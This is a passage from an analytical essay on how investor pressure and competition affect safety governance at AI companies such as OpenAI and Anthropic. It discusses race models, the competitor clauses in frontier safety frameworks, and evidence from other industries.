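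The later bills are harder to meet, because about $826 billion falls due after the first year, more than 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has agreed to spend this money because it expects to keep growing quickly. The company can afford a pause of several months, but if its directors chose much slower growth for years, it might not be able to pay for the computing power it has agreed to buy.

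### Tallarita's argument about capital

Investors usually cannot take back money they have already invested, but they can refuse to provide more. Private investors often pay in stages, so that the company gets the next payment only if it meets certain conditions. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who points out that venture capitalists could use staged payments to push a company to give safety a lower priority.

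In a December 2023 article, *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Roberto Tallarita argued that even creative structures would struggle to control the profit motive. The legal scholar Matteo Gatti sets out the argument in a 2024 review for the online journal Jotwell:

1. Developing advanced AI requires large investments, and most investors want profit.
2. If a company's rules limit profit only loosely, investors can get around them. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI, but by hiring Altman and his team it could have got much of what made the company valuable without paying the other shareholders.
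3. If the rules limit profit strictly, investors will prefer a company that is vaguer about how much profit it will give up. The strict company will raise less money and fall behind.

Suppose investors can turn $100 into $160 elsewhere, while an AI company could turn it into $200 if it never put safety before profit. If the company's rules clearly require it to give up 30% of that $200 for safety, investors expect $140 and invest elsewhere. If the rules are vague and investors guess that it will give up only 10%, they expect $180 and invest. The vague company can get the money even if its directors privately intend to be as careful as the strict company's, at least until investors find out.

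Tallarita concludes that company boards can help for a time but that governments must control the most serious risks. His argument holds even if investors have nothing against safety, as long as they have better places to put their money, which is more likely when several AI companies are looking for funding.

### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, investors reportedly began demanding that the company change its nonprofit structure, according to Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*. The investors had learned that the directors owed them no duty and could put their money at risk. In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares in the corporation and do charitable work in areas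 such as health and education.

Investors made this change a condition of their funding. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that could let investors reclaim the money with 10% interest if it did not convert within two years. In March 2025 it announced a $40 billion round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Obsolete cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would have to return $20 billion of this if it did not convert by the end of 2025.

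The board supported the plan, although it might have been expected to defend the nonprofit's control. Obsolete found that at least seven of the ten directors OpenAI listed as independent, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. The company had judged independence by whether directors owned its shares. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), said the law also considers directors' interests in OpenAI's suppliers and customers.

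Critics argued that no payment could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of the company. Its purpose was to ensure that AI far more capable than today's benefited everyone, and it already controlled one of the companies most likely to build such AI. A former employee compared the plan to selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology. Twelve former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against the conversion, and a coalition of about 50 nonprofits asked California's attorney general to investigate.

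The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who did not depend on OpenAI's investors, could block the plan. Chan Loui said they had no deadline for their decision and that OpenAI could not hurry them. Michael Dorff, also of UCLA, thought OpenAI could meet its investors' deadline only by settling with everyone who might block the plan.

In May 2025, after talks with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The October settlement let the for-profit arm become a public benefit corporation but left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The restructuring also removed the limit on investors' profits, and SoftBank went ahead with its full investment.

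OpenAI's investors accepted a compromise that gave them the chance of unlimited profit but left the nonprofit in control. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Tallarita's argument, because the need for capital did not undo the whole structure. But OpenAI's board had been willing to give up the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit kept it because two public officials had to approve the change, and the company could not turn to other officials as it could to other investors. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so its board could not count on the same protection.

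### What stock-market listings change

Anthropic sold its first public shares in November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, the most a company has ever raised in a stock-market listing. The offering price was $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic had announced eight days earlier, and trading opened at $111.50.

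Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duties as a public benefit corporation might make some investors value its shares less. Investors still bought every share on offer, although the prospectus warned that the company might put its mission ahead of profit. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options, compared with the $2 trillion discussed in early October. There is no good reason to attribute that difference to its governance.

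The listing is strong evidence against the view that investors will never fund a company with safety guardians. It fits Tallarita's claim about vague promises much better, since Anthropic has never said how much profit it would give up. Investors may have bought the shares because they expected that the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders would rarely use their powers against shareholders.

Public shareholders have less direct leverage over Anthropic than SoftBank had over OpenAI. Anthropic already has their money, so no single investor can hold back half of a funding round until the company changes its rules, as SoftBank could. Shareholders can't outvote the founders or dismiss the directors whom the Trust elects, so those who dislike a safety delay can only sell their shares.

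If many shareholders sell, however, the share price falls, and Anthropic has to give up more of the company to raise the same amount. Suppose it needs another $100 billion. At a value of $2 trillion, it would have to sell new shares worth 5% of its existing value. If a delay halved that value, the figure would rise to 10%. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more computing power than it has already ordered, so it may well have to return to investors.

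Anthropic has also borrowed money. Its bonds have a BB+ rating, one step below investment grade, and Mowshowitz reports that some of its riskier debt was yielding about 8.5%. Lenders earn nothing extra if the company does very well, so they may care more than shareholders about avoiding a disaster. But the company has to pay them on time, and they could charge more for the next loan if a delay reduced revenue.

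Some of the new shareholders also have leverage as suppliers. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. All six make or design chips or sell computing power, so Anthropic will still need their products even though its founders can outvote them.

The share price may not have its full effect until 2027. Most existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, until mid-May. The founders and other large holders agreed to wait for up to a year, although the terms let some of them sell earlier. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record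 IPO*. The shares rose by more than 34% that day, so shareholders had not yet lost money because of the promise.

OpenAI is still private, and listing its shares would make it less dependent on a few large private investors. Those investors and the buyers of its new shares will have the most influence before it lists, while OpenAI needs them to accept its terms. They could again ask it to weaken the Foundation's control. OpenAI would have to give the attorneys general advance notice of any significant change to its governance, so investors could not settle the matter with the company alone.

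## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A board can come under competitive pressure even if nobody threatens to leave. Its directors may conclude that stopping would only let a less careful company take the lead, so they may release a risky model because they think their mission requires it. Neither legal insulation from investors nor OpenAI's mission-only rule protects against this argument.

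### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s depends only on the winner's precautions.

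A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the teams' enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners does.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous.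 The gain and the loss balance when:

s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If µ is 2 and e is 1, teams in a two-team race take every precaution. In a five-team race, they choose a safety level of only 0.4, which makes a disaster 60% likely. If the five teams were half as hostile to each other, they would choose 0.8, and the risk would fall to 20%.

The teams' knowledge of each other matters too. These are the chances of disaster from the model's formulas when µ is 2 and e is 1:

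| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak lowers its safety level to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety.

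Adding competitors can lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability and µ is 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

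AI companies can test each other's released models, so they know a good deal about their rivals' capabilities. According to the theoretical model, this knowledge could make a close race more dangerous. But the model's percentages depend on invented values and don't forecast real risks.

The model's result also changes if teams can see each other's precautions and respond. If every team knows that its rivals will immediately match any cut in safety, a cut gains no lead and only makes a disaster more likely, so every team does best by taking full precautions. If teams can make cuts in secret, or rivals take months to respond, a team can again benefit from cutting corners. Making precautions public can therefore make a race safer, even though public knowledge of capabilities can make it more dangerous.

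A board that cares more about avoiding disaster than about who wins can still have a reason to race if it believes its rival is less careful. If it thinks its own AI would succeed with probability 0.95 and the rival's with probability 0.92, winning is worth 0.03 to it even without any hostility. In the model, a team with an e of 0 has no reason to cut corners, but that is because all teams are equally careful.

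### When stopping lowers the risk

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is:

- 5% if the careful company keeps the lead;
- 8% if it stops and a rival takes the lead;
- 2% if it stops and the rival stops too.

These figures are illustrative, like the others in this example. If p is the chance that the rival follows, then:

risk after stopping = 2% × p + 8% × (1 − p) = 8% − 6% × p

This is below 5% only if p is more than one half. If the rival has a 30% chance of following, stopping raises the risk to 6.2%. If it has a 70% chance, stopping lowers the risk to 3.8%. In general, stopping helps if the chance that the rival follows is greater than:

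(risk if rival leads − risk if company leads) / (risk if rival leads − risk if both stop)

A board that sees a 40% chance that its rival will stop should carry on, although everyone would be safer if both companies stopped. The rival's board may be making the same calculation. An agreement to slow down together could get them out of this position, because each would have more reason to expect the other to stop.

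The threat of staff leaving makes the argument stronger. If the careful company's researchers would join the rival after a pause, the rival might move faster, and the risk if it leads might rise from 8% to 9%. The company would then need a 57% chance, rather than 50%, that the rival would follow.

### What the argument assumes

The case against stopping requires the company to be safer than its rival. If the risk with the rival in front were 6% instead of 8%, stopping would help whenever the rival had more than a 25% chance of following. If both companies were equally safe, stopping would help if there were any chance of the rival following.

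The board must also judge this impartially, which is difficult because directors get much of their information from managers who believe in their own company and own shares in it. Two rival companies can each believe they are the more careful one, though at least one must be wrong. Suppose the true risk if the rival leads is 6%, but the board believes it is 8%. If there is a 40% chance that the rival would also stop, the board carries on and accepts a 5% risk, when stopping would have reduced it to 4.4%.

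Outside comparisons give a board limited help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, so Anthropic's directors can't conclude from them alone that their company is more careful than its rivals. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

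The argument also assumes that the careful company's progress doesn't speed up its rivals. A better model shows competitors what is possible and gives their managers and investors a reason to hurry. Helen Toner made a similar complaint about the release of ChatGPT in a 2023 paper. If this effect raises the risk from 5% to 7% when the careful company is ahead, stopping helps whenever the rival has more than about a 17% chance of following.

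A board can usually choose something between stopping completely and carrying on at full speed. A company with a six-month lead could spend five months on safety and still be ahead. The argument about careless rivals justifies keeping a lead, but not using all of it to go faster.

The argument also gets weaker as AI becomes more dangerous, unless the gap between the companies grows enough to offset this. Suppose the risk is now 20% with the careful company in front, 25% with the rival in front and still 2% if both stop. The careful company's advantage has grown from three percentage points to five. But stopping now reduces the risk if the rival has more than a 22% chance of following, because both companies have become so dangerous that a joint stop would achieve much more. A board that considers only whether its company is safer than the rival could miss this change.

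### The clauses in the companies' safety policies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a policy on catastrophic risks from their models, and all three allow for the possibility that rivals will be less careful. A competitor clause relaxes a safety commitment when rivals do not observe a comparable one. OpenAI's clause fits this definition directly. DeepMind compares itself with rivals as part of its ordinary risk assessment, while Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations.

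| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| What matters about rivals | Whether one has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Whether similarly capable public models have few safeguards | Whether Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all close rivals have strong safeguards |
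| Effect | OpenAI may change its own requirements | DeepMind may judge that its release adds little risk | Anthropic promises to delay if needed in those two situations, but not in others |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal group | Internal governance bodies | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Role of the board or guardians | The Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions and can halt a release | No comparable guardians | The board and the Trust must approve the risk report if comparison with rivals plays a major role |

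#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in a field such as biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

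OpenAI may change these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions when it announced the clause. It must:

- confirm that the level of risk outside the company has really changed;
- announce publicly that it is changing its requirements;
- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
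- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The public announcement is the most useful condition for outsiders, because it would let them examine OpenAI's reasons. The other three conditions depend on OpenAI's judgment of itself and a competitor.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee oversees their decision and could halt a release made under relaxed rules. But it would have no reason to halt the release if it accepted the argument about careless rivals. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

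#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes the safeguards on other public models as one of several factors in deciding whether a potentially dangerous model is safe enough to release. If similar models with few safeguards are already available, the company considers the additional risk from releasing its own likely to be low. It does not have to find that a rival has recently done something dangerous before taking rivals into account.

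DeepMind applies this reasoning to the risk that people will misuse a released model, but does not list it as a factor when assessing safeguards on models that could automate AI research. For both kinds of model, however, DeepMind can treat its protection against theft as adequate if it matches or exceeds that of rivals' similar models. A policy like this can leave every company with weak security, as long as no company's is much weaker than the rest.

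DeepMind also argues that some precautions protect society only if every relevant company adopts them. This is true of precautions against misuse, since a criminal who can't get help from one model can try another. It is less true of precautions against an accident inside DeepMind, which could work whatever its rivals did.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new governance section thin and says the company still relies on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

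#### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy has two parts. One sets out what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes clear that the company cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It does promise to act in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
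|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that strong argument | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their level of safety |
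| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises first appeared in version 3.0, in February 2026. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI systems doing AI research dramatically speed up progress. The two promises to delay don't apply to less capable models, for which Anthropic has other safeguards.

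The promises also do not cover the hardest case, in which a less careful competitor is close behind. Anthropic is still free to stop in that case and says it would strongly consider doing so, but it has not promised to. Anthropic (2026) stated this freedom more clearly in April, after readers asked about the February wording.

Anthropic must have clear or strong evidence about its competitors before either promise to delay applies, so uncertainty makes delay less likely. If a rival keeps its best model secret, Anthropic may be unable to show that it has a lead. In the second situation, a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. If four competitors each have an independent 80% chance of showing that they have strong safeguards, there is only a 41% chance that all four will.

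The second promise can still make a careful rival more willing to take precautions, because if it knows Anthropic will match them, it has less reason to fear losing the lead. Both companies could then be safer, like the matching teams in the race model. For this to work, each company must be able to check the other's precautions, and the promise must apply before either gains a decisive advantage.

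#### The approval of Anthropic's board and Trust

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. They then send their decision to the board and the Trust.

"Marginal risk" is the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk other companies' models already pose. If an argument based on marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to move forward, the rule changes, and both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

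This gives the trustees a direct say in one kind of safety decision, whereas they can usually act only through the directors they elect. They should be involved in this decision because managers have the most to gain from believing that their rivals are worse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company.

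But the trustees' power is limited. Someone has to decide whether comparison with rivals played a "major" role, and the managers who prepare the report are best placed to describe it as minor. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model, so a model may already be on sale when the trustees vote. The board can also change the policy without the Trust's consent, after consulting it.

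### How standards can fall together

Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against their competitors' could gradually weaken their standards together. Suppose three companies have safeguards that score 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a fourth releases a similar model with safeguards that score 40. One of the three can lower its score to 50 and still claim to be more careful than the fourth. The other two now see two less careful rivals and lower their scores to 50 too. If the fourth company then drops to 30, the process can start again.

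OpenAI's requirement that a change not meaningfully increase overall risk could stop this, but only if OpenAI counts how other companies would respond. If four companies each add half a percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe, and each decides that its own addition is too small to matter, together they add about two points.

It is also hard to tell who could stop the process at most companies. Stelling and her co-authors found that many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like a pause, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

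The law provides only a weak check. According to the study, California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but what counts as a violation is unclear. Such a fine is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The threat of a fine could also encourage companies to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break.

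### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, listing levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. As worded there, the commitment did not depend on what rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause and calls the February 2026 version the most significant update so far.

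Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition from less careful rivals. If it paused while others went ahead, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

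Anthropic (2026) also explained what it had learned from the old policy:

- **Some parts had worked.** The pledge pushed Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It introduced the required safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.
- **Dangerous capabilities were hard to measure.** Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that newer models were available by the time they finished. This made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.
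- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that they would help to enforce strict safeguards by the time its models needed them. In the United States, policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Some future safeguards might be impossible for one company.** The research organisation RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

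Anthropic said it could have kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose. It instead published a more modest plan for itself and a stricter one for the industry.

### Objections to Anthropic's reasons

Critics objected that Anthropic had presented the old pledge as unconditional, and could have said in 2023 if it meant to pause only when others did. Defenders replied that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Both points are correct, but reserving the right to change a promise is different from making the promise conditional. Employees who joined Anthropic because of the pledge could reasonably have expected it to hold when competition became difficult.

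Kaplan's explanation also removes much of the reason for a unilateral commitment. A company's promise to pause matters most when competitors are moving quickly and stopping would be expensive. It matters little when every company is careful, because the others will probably take similar precautions anyway. A promise that no longer applies when competitors move quickly therefore gives the board little support when it needs it.

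The difficulty of stopping state hackers justifies dropping the pledge only when combined with the argument about less careful rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic would not train or release a model it could not protect well enough. No company can provide that protection, which could be a reason for all of them to stop. It is a reason to carry on only if stopping alone would do more harm than good.

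OpenAI and DeepMind adopted policies similar to the first one even though nobody forced them to, which is evidence that competitors sometimes follow. But publishing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on a valuable model, so their response is weak evidence of whether they would have joined a pause. Anthropic's experience with governments is a further reason to doubt that a pause would have spread.

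The pledge may also have helped directors in a way that the new policy doesn't. A board that has publicly promised to pause can cite that promise when staff or investors object. Without one, it has to justify each delay individually, using uncertain evidence about its own models and even less certain evidence about its rivals'. Investors who bought shares under the pledge also had less reason to complain if the company kept it.

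But the old pledge was less binding than it looked, since Anthropic could remove it and did. The company can still stop without a pledge, and both it and OpenAI paused some of their work in 2026. If Anthropic had kept a rule its leaders no longer believed in, they might have been tempted to interpret the evidence so that the rule never applied. The new policy at least requires them to admit when they think their models pose a serious risk, even if they believe their rivals' models are worse. Employees can check some of this, because Anthropic must share the full Risk Report with at least 200 of them.

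## Does competition systematically weaken safety governance?

OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in 2026 because less careful rivals might go ahead. Two cases don't show that competition regularly has this effect. The general claim depends on four premises:

1. Restraint is costly. A company that delays or limits a product for safety reasons loses money or time.
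2. Rivals that avoid the cost gain an advantage.
3. Staff, customers or investors then move to those rivals, or credibly threaten to.
4. The board gives way, or people with more commercial aims replace it.

Competition defeats a safety decision in this way only if all four steps occur. Suppose restraint is costly 90% of the time, rivals gain in 80% of those cases, people threaten to leave in 70% of those, and the board then gives way 60% of the time. Although each step is more likely than not, the board gives way in only about 30% of all cases.

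A weaker version of the claim is that competition makes companies somewhat less careful on average, even if most safety decisions stand. This is harder to test, because a board that expects a safety decision to be overturned may never propose it.

### Weiss on informal control

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss argues in detail for the fourth premise. He distinguishes formal control, such as board seats and vetoes, from the informal control held by anyone the company cannot do without. If an investor withholds the next stage of funding, the company can look for money elsewhere, but other investors may take the refusal as a bad sign. A supplier of computing power or a famous founder can have similar influence.

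Weiss shows that even directors who care only about society may give in to pressure from an investor. In his example, a start-up is about to release its first product. A safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10, but the only investor threatens to let the company fail unless it releases the product immediately. If the company fails, the product's value is zero.

| Value without / with the feature | What the board would do if free to choose | What it does under pressure | Loss to society |
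|---|---|---|---|
| −15 / −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 / 5 | Add the feature and release | Release nothing | 5 |
| 5 / 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last case, the board gives up the safety feature because a less safe product is still better for society than none. Only directors who put minimising risk above everything else would resist, and Weiss thinks they would harm society by withholding useful products.

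The investor in this example can apply pressure without a rival AI company. A rival would make the board's position worse, because closing down is worth zero only if nobody else releases something harmful. If the staff in the second case would take their work to a competitor and release a product worth −8, the board would do less harm by releasing its own unsafe product, worth −5.

The example also assumes that the investor would let its own investment fail and that the company is desperate for cash. Neither assumption holds for Anthropic today. Weiss himself expects safety-minded directors to do better at companies that depend less on investors, on their founders' knowledge or on a partner's computing power.

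Weiss also describes how competition could weaken safety governance even if no board gives in to pressure. Investors may pay less for shares in a company whose guardians can block a sale, and founders may work less hard if guardians can replace them. Companies with such rules could therefore grow more slowly, and fewer people would start them. OpenAI and Anthropic could adopt unusual rules because investors were so eager to fund their founders. Weiss is not surprised that OpenAI's investors demanded changes as its need for capital grew.

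Companies with a legal duty to consider the public are rare. Weiss cites a count by Michael Dorff and colleagues of 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture capital investments overall. He reports that scholars mostly attribute this rarity to legal uncertainty. Many founders may also not want the form. Anthropic's guardians did not deter investors, but most start-ups would have less bargaining power.

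### The hybrid governance trap

Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, think the problem comes from combining a nonprofit's purpose with a company's need for profit. They argue that ordinary companies can grow but may sacrifice the quality of the knowledge they produce, while nonprofits protect their mission but struggle to raise money. In their view, hybrids such as OpenAI inherit both weaknesses, a condition they call "dual incoherence".

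*Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that OpenAI's nonprofit lacks the independent, community-minded board of a traditional charity, and that shareholders and takeover bids do not discipline the business below it as they do ordinary companies. The directors who represent the public have legal authority but no money or staff of their own, while people closer to investors run the company. Law professors Levine-Schnur and Ofir call this division "fiduciary fragmentation". They cite Altman's return in 2023 as evidence that competition, investors' expectations and the need to keep staff overwhelmed the nonprofit's control.

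They also think the problem gets harder to fix with time. Once a hybrid has thousands of employees and investors have put in billions, dismantling it is economically and politically difficult, even if everyone can see that it works badly.

Their argument supports the fourth premise but doesn't depend on competition. Public-minded directors who have no resources and get all their information from managers could lose control of a monopoly too. An ordinary company also has to keep its staff and investors, so OpenAI's 2023 crisis doesn't show that the hybrid form was at fault. Investors later wanted to use a restructuring to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, but the nonprofit kept it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such control is only symbolic.

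As an alternative, they point to Apertus, an open-source language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre developed as public infrastructure. Its developers don't need to satisfy investors, but they also aren't competing to build the most capable models, so Apertus offers little evidence of how a nonprofit would cope with that competition.

### Evidence from other industries

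#### Vehicle emissions tests

New York State licenses private businesses to test cars' emissions and sets the price of a test. A station that fails a car may lose the owner's repair business, so it has a reason to pass cars that should fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They compared stations with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and area.

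The pass rate rose by about 0.09 percentage points with each additional competitor. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means that slightly more than one in every 100 cars that would have failed passed instead.

Higher pass rates could have had other causes, such as neighbouring stations teaching each other how to cheat. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and could not lose customers. These stations did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition also had little effect on luxury cars' results, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. At stations open to the public, failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year.

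New stations, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition. The effect was also larger for older cars, because the testing rules made their faults easier to hide. If AI companies respond the same way, competition will probably do the most damage to precautions that outsiders cannot easily check.

This is good evidence that the risk of losing customers makes companies less careful. AI companies have a similar incentive when customers dislike a safeguard, such as a filter that refuses too many harmless requests. But an AI company can also compete by cutting prices or improving its product in ways unrelated to safety, while a testing station sells the result of the safety check itself and cannot attract customers with a lower price. The study also provides little evidence about the fourth premise, because it does not examine whether any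 station had directors who tried to resist the pressure.

#### Credit ratings and carmakers

Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay. Moody's and S&P dominated this business until Fitch became a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that Moody's and S&P's ratings then rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. An early draft, *Reputation and competition* (Becker and Milbourn, 2009), presents the case as a test of whether competition weakens agencies' incentive to protect their reputations. An agency that expects lower future profits has less to lose by damaging its reputation.

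Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) later disputed the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* Fitch might have gained the most business in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. When they allowed for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. The emissions research supports the general claim much more firmly, because its comparison group could not lose customers.

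Rating agencies are more like the outside firms that evaluate AI models than like an AI company's board. If AI companies can choose and pay their evaluators, a strict evaluator could lose work to a lenient one. A board that relied on the lenient evaluator would get poor information even if nobody threatened the board itself.

Carmakers are a closer comparison to AI companies, since they are large manufacturers that have to meet safety or environmental rules. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating, using data on cars' actual emissions, their prices, the strictness of the rules and the number of similar models on sale. Volkswagen had installed devices that could detect when a car was being tested and change how it ran, so its board could not have learned the real emissions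 from official test results alone.

#### Foundation-owned companies

Nonprofit foundations control many successful companies in Denmark. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied more than 100 of these companies and found that they tended to perform better financially when the foundation's leaders kept more distance from the company's managers. Nonprofit control can therefore survive in a competitive market without the foundation running the business itself.

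But Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial performance, and a safety board has to be willing to reduce it. A foundation whose aims fit well with its company's profits, such as Novo Nordisk's, may never have to make that choice. Long survival is weaker evidence in the case of OpenAI's Foundation, which may have to halt the company's most valuable product.

The quality of outside supervision matters too. In work on nonprofit control that Weiss quotes, Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg write that American attorneys general often enforce charity law weakly, "with limited resources and infrequent regulatory actions". The attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened at OpenAI in 2025, but the company was famous and thousands of people were watching. A less prominent AI developer probably couldn't count on as much attention.

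### Oversight in the companies' safety frameworks

If competition weakens safety governance, we might expect AI companies to promise little oversight in their published safety policies. We can partly test this with scores from Stelling and colleagues, who assessed 12 companies' policies in December 2025, quoting the relevant passages and explaining each score.

The study's risk governance category includes board-level oversight, decision-making, internal challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The median company scored 20% in this category. A company that matched the best score among the 12 companies on each criterion would get 75%. This gap of 55 percentage points was the widest in the study.

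| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk governance, median company | 20% |
| Risk governance, combining the best practice of all 12 | 75% |
| Having a dedicated executive in charge of risk | Median 0%; Anthropic 75% |
| Involvement of internal auditors | Seven of 12 companies scored 0% |

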